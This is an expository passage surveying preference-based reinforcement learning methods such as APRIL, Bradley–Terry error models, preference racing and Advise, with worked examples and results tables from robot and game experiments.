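1. *Demonstration.* The robot carries out a new policy while the trainer watches.
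2. *Ranking.* The trainer places the new policy in her ranking of all the policies she has seen.
3. *Learning.* From the ranking, the program learns to predict how good the trainer would find any policy.
4. *Self-training.* The robot tries out many new policies by itself, scores them with this prediction and chooses one to show next.

The third step requires a description of each policy. In the experiments, a small neural network turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. The network's weights would be a poor description, because a small change in them can alter the robot's behaviour completely, and quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. The distance to the goal would be very useful, but it isn't available to the robot.

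The researchers therefore described a policy by what the robot senses and does while following it. At each time step, the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands as a list of numbers. If the list differs from every situation on file by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ in at least one number, the program files it as a new situation. The description of the policy is a histogram with one entry for each situation $s_i$, giving the fraction of the $H$ time steps that the robot spent close to it:

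$$\mu[i] = \frac{\text{number of steps } h \text{ with } \|x_h - s_i\|_\infty < \varepsilon}{H}$$

Suppose a robot has one sensor and one motor, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.45, as in the experiments. Its first record is (0.1, 0.9), which means that nothing is ahead and the robot is driving fast. This becomes situation 1. The next record, (0.2, 0.8), is close enough to count as the same situation. Later the robot records (0.9, 0.1), which means that an obstacle is ahead and it is driving slowly. This becomes situation 2. If the robot spends 1,500 of 2,000 steps near the first situation and 500 near the second, the histogram is (0.75, 0.25). When a later policy leads to a third situation, the program adds a zero to the end of the old histogram.

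The robot can build these histograms from its own log, without a map or a programmer's idea of what matters. But the histograms don't record the order of events. A robot that explores and then stops at a wall has the same histogram as one that waits at the wall and then explores. The number of situations also grows exponentially as the threshold gets finer, although it stayed below 1,000 in these experiments.

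### Turning a ranking into a score

The prediction is a weighted sum of the histogram's entries, $J(\mu) = \langle w, \mu \rangle$. To find the weights, the program uses a ranking support vector machine, a method that looks for the smallest weights that reproduce a given order. If the trainer has ranked $t$ policies and their histograms are numbered from worst to best, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \;\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i>j}\xi_{ij}$$

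$$\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle - \langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij}, \qquad \xi_{ij}\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i>j$$

Each of the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs has one constraint, which requires the better policy to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The slack variables $\xi_{ij}$ allow violations of these constraints, subject to a penalty, much as Maclin and colleagues' soft constraints allowed a learner to break advice.

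Suppose the trainer has seen two policies and prefers the one with histogram (0.25, 0.75) to the one with (0.75, 0.25). Without slack, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint are −1 for the first situation and +1 for the second. The better policy then scores 0.5 and the worse one −0.5. A new policy with histogram (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.8, so the program predicts that the trainer will like it even more. She may not if she liked the robot spending some time near the wall but doesn't want it to stay there. If she ranks the new policy below the other two, the program has to find different weights.

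This turns a judgement about a whole run into a judgement about the situations in it. Each time step near situation $i$ adds $w_i/H$ to the score, so $J$ is the robot's average reward per time step, with the weights serving as the reward. No one had to write this reward by hand, and it can change as the trainer sees better policies. A situation can look valuable early on because only the better of several poor policies reached it, then lose its weight later.

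### Looking for something the trainer hasn't seen

The score has a blind spot. A situation that no demonstrated policy has reached has a weight of zero, so the program sees no benefit in going there. A robot that only followed the score would repeat variations on what the trainer already liked. For this reason, Akrour and colleagues added a term for novelty and had the robot look for policies that maximise

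$$F(\mu) = J(\mu) + \alpha\,\min_{u}\,\Delta(\mu,\mu_u), \qquad \Delta(\mu,\mu_u) = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The minimum is over the policies the trainer has seen. Here $a$ is the number of situations only the new policy visits, $b$ the number only the old one visits, and $c$ the number both visit. If each visits ten situations, $\Delta$ is −1 when they share all ten, 0.5 when they share five, and 2 when they share none. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of novelty. It rises when a demonstrated policy beats all earlier ones and falls by a smaller factor otherwise.

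To search for a good policy, the program takes the best one so far, makes seven variants by adding random noise to the network's weights, runs each variant to get its histogram, and keeps the one with the highest $F$. In the maze experiment it did this ten times between demonstrations, so the robot made 70 runs of its own for each one it showed the trainer.

The researchers proved that this process makes progress on a simple problem called RiverSwim, a corridor of $N$ cells with the goal at the far end. Suppose the best policy so far goes right in the first few cells and then turns back. A random variant has at least a $1/(eN)$ probability of getting exactly one cell further, which is about 7% for five cells. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the program then ranks this variant above every policy that gets no further than the old turning point. In RiverSwim, all that matters is getting further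 along a line, so the problem is unusually well suited to a method that scores the situations visited.

### Mazes, pairs of robots and a small grid

Akrour and colleagues presented the method as a way to do without simulators, but they tested it in simulation so that others could repeat the experiments. A simulated trainer with perfect knowledge of the task did the ranking. All results are averages over 41 runs.

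In the first task, a robot had to cross a maze to a green zone. Its sensors had a range of only 6 centimetres, so it could not tell apart places far from a wall. The simulated trainer preferred the policy that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was under 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. On average, the robot first reached the green zone after 39 demonstrations. It took 140 demonstrations without the learned score, when the trainer had to judge every variant.

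When the program learned its score from the network's weights instead of the histograms, it hardly learned anything, and the saving disappeared. Choosing the first two policies carefully made almost no difference after the first few steps.

In the second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The simulated trainer counted the tiles that either robot visited while the robots were within 100 units of each other. Joint exploration is hard to achieve by chance, since most policies send the robots off separately and a robot can hardly tell the other from an obstacle. Here the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 10.

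In the third task, the agent had to reach the opposite corner of a 4-by-4 grid and stay there. For comparison, the researchers used novelty search, which ignores the trainer's judgement and always shows the policy that differs most from earlier ones. Novelty search found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, and preference-based learning at about the 30th, because trying something different each time is enough in a space this small. But novelty search doesn't return to what worked, so it found two optimal policies on average in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with about 25 for the preference-based method. In the maze and the two-robot task, novelty search did worse than the search without a learned score.

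A person could probably replace the simulated trainer in the maze task, because she could see the whole maze from above and how far the robot got. In the two-robot task, she couldn't count the tiles that the robots visit while close together. She would have to judge by impression whether they explored as a pair, so her ranking would be less consistent than the simulated one. The factor of 10 comes from this task, where a person would be the poorest substitute for the program.

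### How much work is one demonstration?

These figures count calls to the trainer, and each call takes a good deal of work. When the robot shows its 39th policy, the trainer has to place it correctly among the 38 others. Her ranking then contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, and the learning step uses all of them.

A person could rank 39 policies without comparing all 741 pairs. She could compare each new policy with the one in the middle of her ranking, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. The 39th policy would take at most six comparisons, and all 39 together at most 171. But she would have to remember the earlier runs or watch recordings of them.

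Counted this way, the advantage in the maze is less clear. A search without a learned score only has to compare each new policy with the best one so far, so it could test 140 policies with 139 comparisons. The preference-based method still saves the trainer from watching about a hundred new runs, but it may not save her any comparisons. A factor of 10, as in the two-robot task, would be a real saving by either count.

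The saving also requires many runs by the robot itself, about 2,600 by the 39th demonstration, each 2,000 steps long. These are easy to do in a simulator, but they cause wear on a physical robot, and someone has to put it back at the start.

### Judging actions or judging runs

Neither 2011 paper tested its method with a person, and the two methods would require quite different work from a human trainer. The German group's algorithm uses judgments of which action is better in a given state. To supply them, a person would compare pairs of runs that begin in the same state with different actions. Each comparison is narrow, with few possible causes for the difference between the runs, but the algorithm needs a great many such comparisons. In the French group's method, the trainer judges complete behaviours and makes far fewer comparisons, but the program has to infer what she liked in a run.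 Akrour and colleagues suspected that people often like or dislike a fragment of a run more than the whole, and they proposed to study this later.

The two methods also differ in how much they need a simulator. To compare actions fairly, the German group's program has to return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in software but usually impossible in the physical world. Cheng and colleagues called this a strong assumption. They needed it partly because they had no counterpart to the Q-learning update, which passes information about later states back to earlier ones, so every state needed its own roll-outs. The French group's robot only has to restart its task, so in principle it can learn without any model of its surroundings, as long as the practice doesn't destroy it.

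The two methods also differ in what they can represent. The German group's program can leave a pair of treatments unranked and keep several goals separate, at least until the label ranker orders the actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open the question of when good choices in each state add up to the best policy overall. The French group's method gives every policy a single score, so it cannot represent incomparable outcomes, and it can reward only what the robot's sensors register. But the score lets the robot evaluate thousands of runs that the trainer never sees. In the deep learning systems of 2017 and later, a neural network was used instead to turn people's comparisons into a reward.

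## Choosing what to ask and allowing for wrong answers, 2012 to 2017

Preference-based policy learning, the French group's 2011 method, required the trainer to place each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones. A program acted as the trainer, so the ranking never contained a mistake. Over the next few years, researchers looked for questions with more useful answers and for ways to learn from a trainer who sometimes answers wrongly.

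### A run that might turn out best

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) simplified the trainer's task to saying whether a new run is better than the best one so far. As before, the program describes a run by a histogram $u$ of the situations the robot was in. It scores the run with a weighted sum $\langle w,u\rangle$, called the run's utility.

In 2011 the program had picked a single set of weights that fitted the trainer's ranking, and it needed a separate bonus for novelty. But a few dozen answers can't pin down hundreds of weights, so a great many sets fit equally well. APRIL takes all of them into account. It looks for the run with the highest *expected utility of selection*, an idea from research on recommendation systems:

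$$EUS(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\; \langle w,u^*\rangle)\big]$$

$u^*$ is the best run so far, and the average is over all weights that fit the answers. The formula takes the maximum because the robot can keep whichever of the two runs the trainer prefers.

Suppose that only two sets of weights still fit, and that they are equally likely:

| Run | Utility under the first set | Utility under the second set | Average | Expected utility of selection |
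|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slight variation on it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trip into an unknown area | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The program shows the trainer the trip into the unknown area, even though that trip has the lowest average utility. If she likes it, the robot has gained a lot; if she doesn't, the robot still has its best run, and the program can discard the first set of weights. The program doesn't need a novelty bonus, because some of the sets of weights that fit give unvisited situations a high value.

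The program can't calculate this average exactly in a space with so many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues used two shortcuts. For each candidate run, the program pretends that the trainer has already answered. It solves the ranking problem of 2011 once with "the new run is better" as an extra constraint, which gives the weights $w^+$, and once with "the new run is worse", which gives $w^-$. Each solution replaces an average over all the weights that agree with that answer. To estimate how likely each answer is, the program uses $1/F$, where $F$ is the quantity that the ranking problem minimises. $F$ is large when the extra constraint leaves little room for weights that fit. The approximate criterion for a policy $\pi$ is then

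$$AEUS(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\langle w^+,u\rangle}{F(w^+)} + \frac{\langle w^-,u^*\rangle}{F(w^-)}\right]$$

The two factors needn't add up to 1, so the result is useful for comparing candidates but isn't an estimate of utility. On an artificial problem with 10 to 100 dimensions, the shortcut came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled sets of weights. Both became less accurate in higher dimensions, where choosing at random did about as well.

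### Fifteen answers for one demonstration

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on the cancer model, with a program as the trainer and 101 runs of each experiment. In both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. A standard evolutionary search using the same simulated trainer didn't catch up in either task. In the talk *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) also compared APRIL with the same method without active selection on the cancer task, and APRIL did significantly better. They concluded that a demonstration of the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback.

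This comparison is less reliable than it seems, because inverse reinforcement learning normally relies on features chosen by an expert, but here it had to use the robot-style histograms. Akrour and colleagues blamed the lack of expert features for its slower progress on Mountain Car, where it took an average of 7 rounds to find an optimal policy, compared with 2 on the cancer task.

The simulated trainer's comparisons were also easy to make. In the cancer task, it preferred the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity, a fixed trade-off of the kind the German group had tried to avoid. On Mountain Car, it compared attempts of up to 1,000 steps with no risk of boredom, whereas Sebag and colleagues noted that people find long demonstrations boring to watch.

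### Short clips from a useful starting point

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the agent show a trainer only two short runs at a time, both starting in the same state, and the trainer indicated which she preferred. They assumed that she had a target policy in mind, which the agent tried to identify with as few questions as possible.

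Their program maintains a probability distribution over policies, whereas APRIL works with a range of utility functions. After each answer, policies that behave more like the preferred clip become more probable. Measuring that similarity requires simulating each candidate policy, so processing each answer takes a lot of computation. However, the program can draw a policy directly from the distribution, without first finding the best policy for some utility function.

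Suppose the program in the corridor example has narrowed the target down to two policies, "always go right" and "go right except in cell 3". Showing the trainer clips of a single move from cell 1 would waste her time, since both policies go right there. If the clips start in cell 3, one policy goes right and the other goes left, so her answer decides between them. Picking questions whose answers would change the distribution most is called active learning. On four benchmark problems, Wilson and colleagues found it substantially more efficient than asking about random pairs.

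Short clips also make credit assignment easier, because fewer moves could have caused the trainer's preference. But someone has to know which starting states are worth asking about, and the agent has to be able to start there. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) argued that this requires expertise, and admitted that their own method, which shows long runs, makes wrong answers more likely. The idea of a target policy is also limiting, because it suits a trainer who knows how the task should be done but not one who can only recognise a good attempt.

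### The Bradley–Terry model

If a program discards every utility function that contradicts an answer, one wrong answer is enough to discard the right function. APRIL did not model wrong answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* that the group could not ignore them when it tried APRIL on a robot.

People are more likely to make mistakes when two options are close. The best-known way to express this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the utilities of two options, then

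$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(u(A)-u(B))\big)}$$

Suppose one run through the corridor takes four moves and another takes six, and each move reduces utility by one. The utilities are −4 and −6, a gap of 2, so the trainer prefers the shorter run with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If the runs were equally long, she would choose each half the time. With a gap of 5, she would choose the shorter run more than 99% of the time.

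The prediction depends only on the gap between the two utilities, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. Changing the unit, however, changes the gap. If each move lowered utility by only 0.1, the gap would be 0.2 and the model would predict that the trainer answers correctly just 55% of the time. A designer who uses the model with a fixed utility function therefore has to add a scale factor for the trainer's reliability.

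The model can also be used to estimate utilities from answers. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, the difference in utility is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. So if mistakes follow the model's pattern, their frequency indicates how much better one option is. A trainer who never made mistakes would reveal only which option was better, however often she answered.

Sebag and colleagues listed the Luce–Shepard rule, a version of this formula for any number of options, as one of the two existing models of error. The other adds noise drawn from a bell curve to the gap. In both, the designer has to choose the amount of noise.

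### How far apart two runs have to be

Akrour and colleagues wanted a model that would let the robot average over this setting. In Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Interactive Robot Education*, the trainer is always right if the gap $z$ between two runs is larger than a threshold $\delta$. Below it, her chance of preferring the first run is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta}$$

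This rises in a straight line from 0 at a gap of $-\delta$ to 1 at a gap of $\delta$. A competent trainer has a small threshold. The robot doesn't know the threshold, so it treats every value from 0 to some maximum $M$ as equally likely and averages over them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

For gaps larger than $M$, the robot assumes that the trainer is always right. The formula gives these chances of a wrong answer:

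| Gap in utility | $M = 0.25$ | $M = 0.5$ | $M = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 45% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

After each answer, the program multiplies the weight of every candidate utility function by the probability of that answer under that function. If $M$ is 0.5 and the trainer wrongly rejects a run that is better by 0.1, the true utility function keeps 24% of its weight, and later correct answers can restore the lost weight.

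In the group's model, the trainer's threshold can be different for every answer. They decided against a single fixed threshold because one gross mistake could then prevent the robot from identifying preferences that are otherwise consistent. Letting the threshold vary slows learning, but it allows for a trainer who changes her mind, or for several people who take turns.

The robot learns about the trainer's competence only in a weak sense, although Akrour and colleagues describe it as learning about both her competence and her preferences. Each answer has its own threshold, so a long series of good answers doesn't lead the robot to treat the next one as more reliable. The designer sets how reliable the answers are assumed to be in advance, by choosing $M$.

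The robot uses this model when it learns from an answer, but not when it chooses what to show next. Akrour and colleagues proved that ignoring mistakes in that choice changes the expected utility of selection by at most about $M/20$. The loss from a mistake equals the gap, and mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so the expected loss is small for both very close and very different pairs. It is largest at a gap of about $0.28M$.

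### Trusting the trainer too little or too much

To test how much the choice of $M$ matters, Akrour and colleagues used a simulated grid of 25 cells in which every move failed half the time. A program played the trainer and made mistakes according to the model, with its own value of $M$. The robot used either the same value or a higher one, and with a higher value it underestimated the trainer. They ran each combination of values 21 times, with 60 answers per run.

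The trainer's real competence mattered most. A robot learned faster from a good trainer it badly underestimated than from a mediocre one it judged correctly. Surprisingly, the robot's distrust also led the same trainer to make more mistakes.

The table above helps to explain this. If two runs differ by 0.1 and the trainer answers correctly, a robot with $M = 0.25$ shifts the odds by about 7.5 to 1 in favour of the right utility functions. A robot with $M = 1$ shifts them by only 2 to 1, so it needs three such answers to learn as much. Meanwhile it keeps showing her mediocre runs that are hard to tell apart, so she makes more mistakes. The more trusting robot soon has better runs to show her. These are easier to compare with the old ones, so she makes fewer mistakes and the robot learns even faster.

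The robot's $M$ was never lower than the trainer's, so the experiment didn't test a robot that trusts its trainer too much. The formula implies that too much trust could be worse than too little. With $M = 0.25$, a single wrong answer about two runs that differ by 0.3 reduces the weight of the true utility function to zero, and no later answer can restore it. With $M = 1$, the same mistake would leave it with 17% of its weight. Sebag and colleagues recommended only a little caution.

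*Programming by Feedback* adds that people are likely to make mistakes at the start of training, when all the runs look equally bad, and at the end, when they are all good and differ only slightly. In either phase the user may get little benefit from answering and become careless, which makes the next runs worse. The paper reports that a few answers were still enough to solve several benchmark problems.

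### A small robot and its designers

The group also tested the method on a physical robot with a human trainer. An e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on, as a first step towards docking with it. The program reduced the camera image to 16 states: five distances combined with three directions, plus one for nothing in sight. It had five actions and started with a model of how likely each one was to lead from one state to another.

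The robot drove for 80 time steps. The trainer then touched its front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or its rear sensors if it was worse, and put the robot back at the start. In all five repetitions of the experiment, five answers were enough for the robot to learn a policy that reached the goal.

In one of them, the trainer's third answer was wrong, so the program gave "nothing in sight" a higher weight than any other state. The policy got worse but recovered after the next answer. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that the task was easy, because the robot could reach its target without losing sight of it.

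The trainers were the researchers, who knew the method and had chosen the task. They gave only a few answers per repetition and still made mistakes, which is good evidence that a learner needs to allow for errors. But there were too few answers to show how the error rate depends on the gap, so they are weak evidence for the particular formula. The tests of trust couldn't check the formula either, because they used it to generate the mistakes.

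Working with the robot also led the group to add a third answer. Often a new run was neither better nor worse than the best one, because both were useless, so *On-board Robot Interactive Training* let the trainer report a tie by touching the side sensors. The program records a tie as two contradictory preferences, one in each direction. Utility functions that rate the two runs equally keep the most weight, and those that rate them very differently lose nearly all of it.

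In a simulated grid, this version reached the target behaviour in only 75% of runs after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues attributed this partly to a crude approximation in the program, and suspected that the simulated trainer also contributed. It rewarded reaching the goal early but not staying there, so the robot kept exploring. They concluded that a trainer has to distinguish good from very good behaviour as well as bad from very bad.

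### Racing policies against each other

Even if the trainer never makes a mistake, a good policy can have an unlucky run and lose to a worse one. In *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search Using a Preference-Based Racing Algorithm*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) worked out how many runs a program has to compare to identify the best policies with confidence.

They counted policy X as better than policy Y if a random run of X is more likely to beat a random run of Y than the reverse. This rule can go round in circles. Suppose there are five possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

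| Policy | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | always 3 |
| B | 4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 1 |
| C | 5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 2 |

B beats A 60% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, but C beats B 64% of the time. The researchers therefore ranked each policy by how many of the others it beats, a method from voting theory under which these three would tie.

In a race, the program runs several policies side by side and compares every run of one with every run of the others. After $n$ runs of each, it calculates the share of comparisons $\hat{s}$ that one policy has won against another (incomparable runs count as half a win), and a margin of error:

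$$\hat{s} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

$K$ is the number of policies, $n_{\max}$ is the maximum number of runs for each, and $\delta$ here is the acceptable chance that the race selects the wrong policies. A pair is settled once its whole interval is above or below one half. The program also stops testing a pair when the result can no longer affect the selection. An evolutionary search then generates new policies from the winners and starts another race. The guarantee covers each race separately, and the group had no proof that the whole search finds a good policy.

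With 7 policies, a $\delta$ of 0.2 and a limit of 100 runs, the margin is still 0.23 at the limit, so one policy would have to win 73% of the comparisons. Running each policy 100 times means 10,000 comparisons for a single pair. The group's refinements reduce this number, but only a program could answer so many questions, and in the experiments fixed rules answered them.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied the method to the cancer model, and this time they also trained policies on the original reward, which gave −60 for a death. After they made the model less deadly, the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses, but more patients survived with them than with any other method. They took this as a sign that the reward didn't express the real objective.

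The result is striking but not surprising, because the rules for comparing treatments put survival before everything else, while the reward let a learner trade survival for smaller tumours. A designer who wanted more survivors could also have tried a penalty larger than 60. The experiment does show that the arbitrary number made a practical difference, and that anyone looking only at the reward would have rated the safer policies as no better than chance.

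The group acknowledged that a human expert's comparisons would be costly. They suggested training a model to imitate the expert and make some of the comparisons for her.

### Learning without a model of the world

Akrour and colleagues' later programs found the best policy for a utility function by planning with known transition probabilities. For most robots nobody knows these. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with a cycle of four steps:

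1. The program estimates a utility function from all the preferences so far.
2. It improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with the utility function as the reward.
3. The agent tries out the new policy ten times.
4. The program picks the most promising of these runs and asks the trainer to compare one with the best so far.

The second step estimates Q-values from recorded moves and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. The policy can change only by a limited amount in each round, which keeps some randomness in the agent's behaviour. This randomness produces new kinds of runs to compare, so the program doesn't have to calculate which run would be most informative.

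For the first step, the researchers compared two approaches. The simpler one looks for weights between −1 and 1 that give preferred runs higher scores, and counts every violation double. The other samples many sets of weights according to how well they explain the $n$ answers so far. If $d$ is the gap that a set of weights implies in favour of the run the trainer preferred, then the probability of her answer is

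$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{1}[d>0] + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

The first term is $(n-1)/n$ if the weights agree with her and 0 if they don't. The second contains the Bradley–Terry formula, with a scale factor $m$. Under this expression, the chance of a wrong answer is at most $1/(2n)$, which is 5% after 10 answers and about 1% after 40. The method therefore assumes that the trainer is almost perfect, and that she becomes more reliable as she gives more answers. Wirth and colleagues left tests with noisy preferences for future work.

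They tried the method on four simulated tasks, computing the preferences from the true rewards. On a small grid, it needed fewer answers than *Programming by Feedback*. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upwards, the median policy after 15 rounds took 211 steps, against 385 for an earlier method by two of the researchers. The simple approach did well on all four tasks and took less than a tenth of a second per estimate, while the sampling took one to two and a half minutes.

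Asking one question per round required between 16 and 41 answers per task, not counting the answers the researchers used while tuning several settings by hand on the same tasks. In Acrobot, they also made sure that every run included a usable preference within the first three rounds, because an agent that moves at random rarely reaches the goal and a trainer can't choose between two failures of the same length.

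### Annotated chess games and the 2017 survey

Annotated chess games already contained a large supply of human judgements. Wirth and Fürnkranz took up the German group's idea of learning from them. They translated the annotators' symbols into preferences between moves and between positions, then fitted a chess program's evaluation function to those preferences. The program learned something from the annotations, but it played worse than it did with its original, hand-tuned function.

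Their explanation was that annotators comment only on interesting positions. Hardly any expert would write that giving away a queen for nothing is a mistake, so the program has little chance to learn what a queen is worth. The judgements were expert and plentiful, but they covered what other chess players might ask about and mostly left out the basics the program needed to learn. This is a good argument for letting the learner choose its own questions.

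Few studies had yet used real human judgements this way when Wirth, Akrour and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017, so the 5 to 40 preferences they report for the best methods came mostly from simulated trainers.

The researchers had aimed for numbers like these from the start. *Interactive Robot Education* states that a method should need no more than a few dozen judgements to be usable in practice. They saw the time comparisons took from the trainer as their main drawback, so they put nearly all their effort into reducing the number needed. Using so few comparisons also kept the utility functions simple. A few dozen yes-or-no answers can guide the weights in a sum over states or features that a designer has prepared, but they contain far too little information to train a neural network that must learn its own features from images.

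## Feedback as evidence about the right policy, 2010 to 2019

While some researchers replaced praise and blame with comparisons, others kept the +1 and −1 but changed how the learner uses them. Cobot and Sophie had treated praise as a reward to maximize. The newer methods treat a +1 as evidence that the action was right, so the learner gains nothing by repeating an action just to collect more praise.

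### Marking recorded battles

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) let people mark an agent's decisions after it had acted. Their agent commanded five soldiers against five enemies in Wargus, a strategy game too fast for anyone to comment on each order or demonstrate good play. After a battle, the user could scroll through the recording and mark any order as good or bad, including orders the agent could have given but didn't. The agent then practised alone for a few minutes, with a task reward based on damage inflicted and suffered, before the next round of marking.

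The marks can show what the agent should have done instead, but they are incomplete. Each soldier has ten possible orders, and a user who marks one as good may consider three others just as good. Judah and colleagues therefore assumed that an unmarked order has an even chance of being acceptable. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the orders marked good and bad in state $s$, the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses an acceptable order is

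$$\frac{1 + \pi(c^+ \mid s) - \pi(c^- \mid s)}{2}$$

This is 1 for a policy that always picks an order marked good, 0 for one that always picks an order marked bad, and 0.5 for one that always picks an unmarked order. The program adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all marked states to get a loss $L$. It then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda U - (1-\lambda)L$$

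where $U$ is the task reward it expects, estimated from the practice battles. The best value of $\lambda$ varied widely between users, so the program tried 11 values from 0 (marks only) to 1 (task reward only), played some battles with each resulting policy, and kept the most successful one.

Ten people who didn't know the system took part, six of them with a background in computer science. The researchers later replayed the marks of the best and the worst user on each of two maps, with up to 100 practice battles. A positive score means that the agent's side won, and its size reflects the health of the survivors:

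| Map | Source of marks | Number of marks | Score without practice | Score after 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | −231 | −79 |
| 1 | User 4 | 33 | 160 | 161 |
| 1 | User 3 | 115 | −96 | 93 |
| 2 | None | 0 | −211 | −34 |
| 2 | User 1 | 36 | 21 | 88 |
| 2 | User 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 |

After 500 battles, the agent without marks had reached only −7 on the first map and 12 on the second. Practice helped most where the marks were worst. User 4's 33 marks helped far more than User 3's 115, so the number of marks is a poor measure of how much help an agent has had.

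In the live sessions, practice seemed to do harm. Nine of the ten users reached a score of 50 with the version that learned only from their marks, but only six did with the version that also practised. Most users gave nearly twice as many marks to the version without practice, which responded almost at once, whereas the other made them wait three to seven minutes. Some practice periods also produced a poor policy that didn't seem to reflect the user's earlier marks. Judah and colleagues thought users' frustration probably made their later marks worse. They expected better results if users could leave the agent to practise and check on it now and then, but hadn't tested this.

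### Advise: counting the votes

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) applied a similar idea to feedback during learning. Their method, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the agent has just taken. The trainer knows the right action, but each label has only a probability $C$ of being correct. $C$ is the trainer's consistency. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then the probability that the action is right is

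$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This is Bayes' rule for a learner that starts with even odds. Each surplus "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 for a consistency of 0.8 but only 1.22 for 0.55:

| Surplus of "right" labels | $C = 0.8$ | $C = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| 14 | over 0.999 | 0.94 |

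An inconsistent trainer needs a surplus of 14 to be as convincing as a consistent one with a surplus of 2. She also needs more labels to gain each point of surplus, because her mistakes cancel many of her correct labels. On average, she needs about 140 labels to reach a surplus of 14, compared with three or four for the consistent trainer to reach 2.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has exactly one right action, so a label for one action affects the probabilities of the others. The resulting policy, $\pi_F$, chooses each action with probability proportional to $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$.

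Meanwhile the agent learns from the task reward with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value. By drawing from these ranges many times and counting how often each action comes out highest, the agent gets a second policy, $\pi_R$. Advise multiplies the two:

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

Suppose a trainer in the corridor example has a consistency of 0.8 and has labelled the step right from cell 3 twice, both times as "right". Her feedback favours going right by 16 to 1. If the agent's own experience favours going left by 7 to 3, the combined odds are 48 to 7 in favour of going right, and the agent goes right 87% of the time. If its experience later favours going left by 99 to 1, it will go right only 14% of the time. The designer doesn't have to decide how many points of task reward a word of praise is worth, or how quickly the trainer's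 influence should fade.

### Four kinds of simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. One of the researchers had labelled the right action in every state beforehand, and a program used these labels to play the trainer. They compared Advise with reward shaping and with Knox and Stone's two best techniques, action biasing and control sharing. In this table, 0 is the result of Bayesian Q-learning alone over 300 episodes and 1 is the highest possible reward:

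| Game | How often the trainer responds | Consistency | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Always | 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Pac-Man | 10% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Pac-Man | 50% | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Pac-Man | Always | 0.55 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| Frogger | Always | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
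| Frogger | 10% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Frogger | 50% | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Frogger | Always | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

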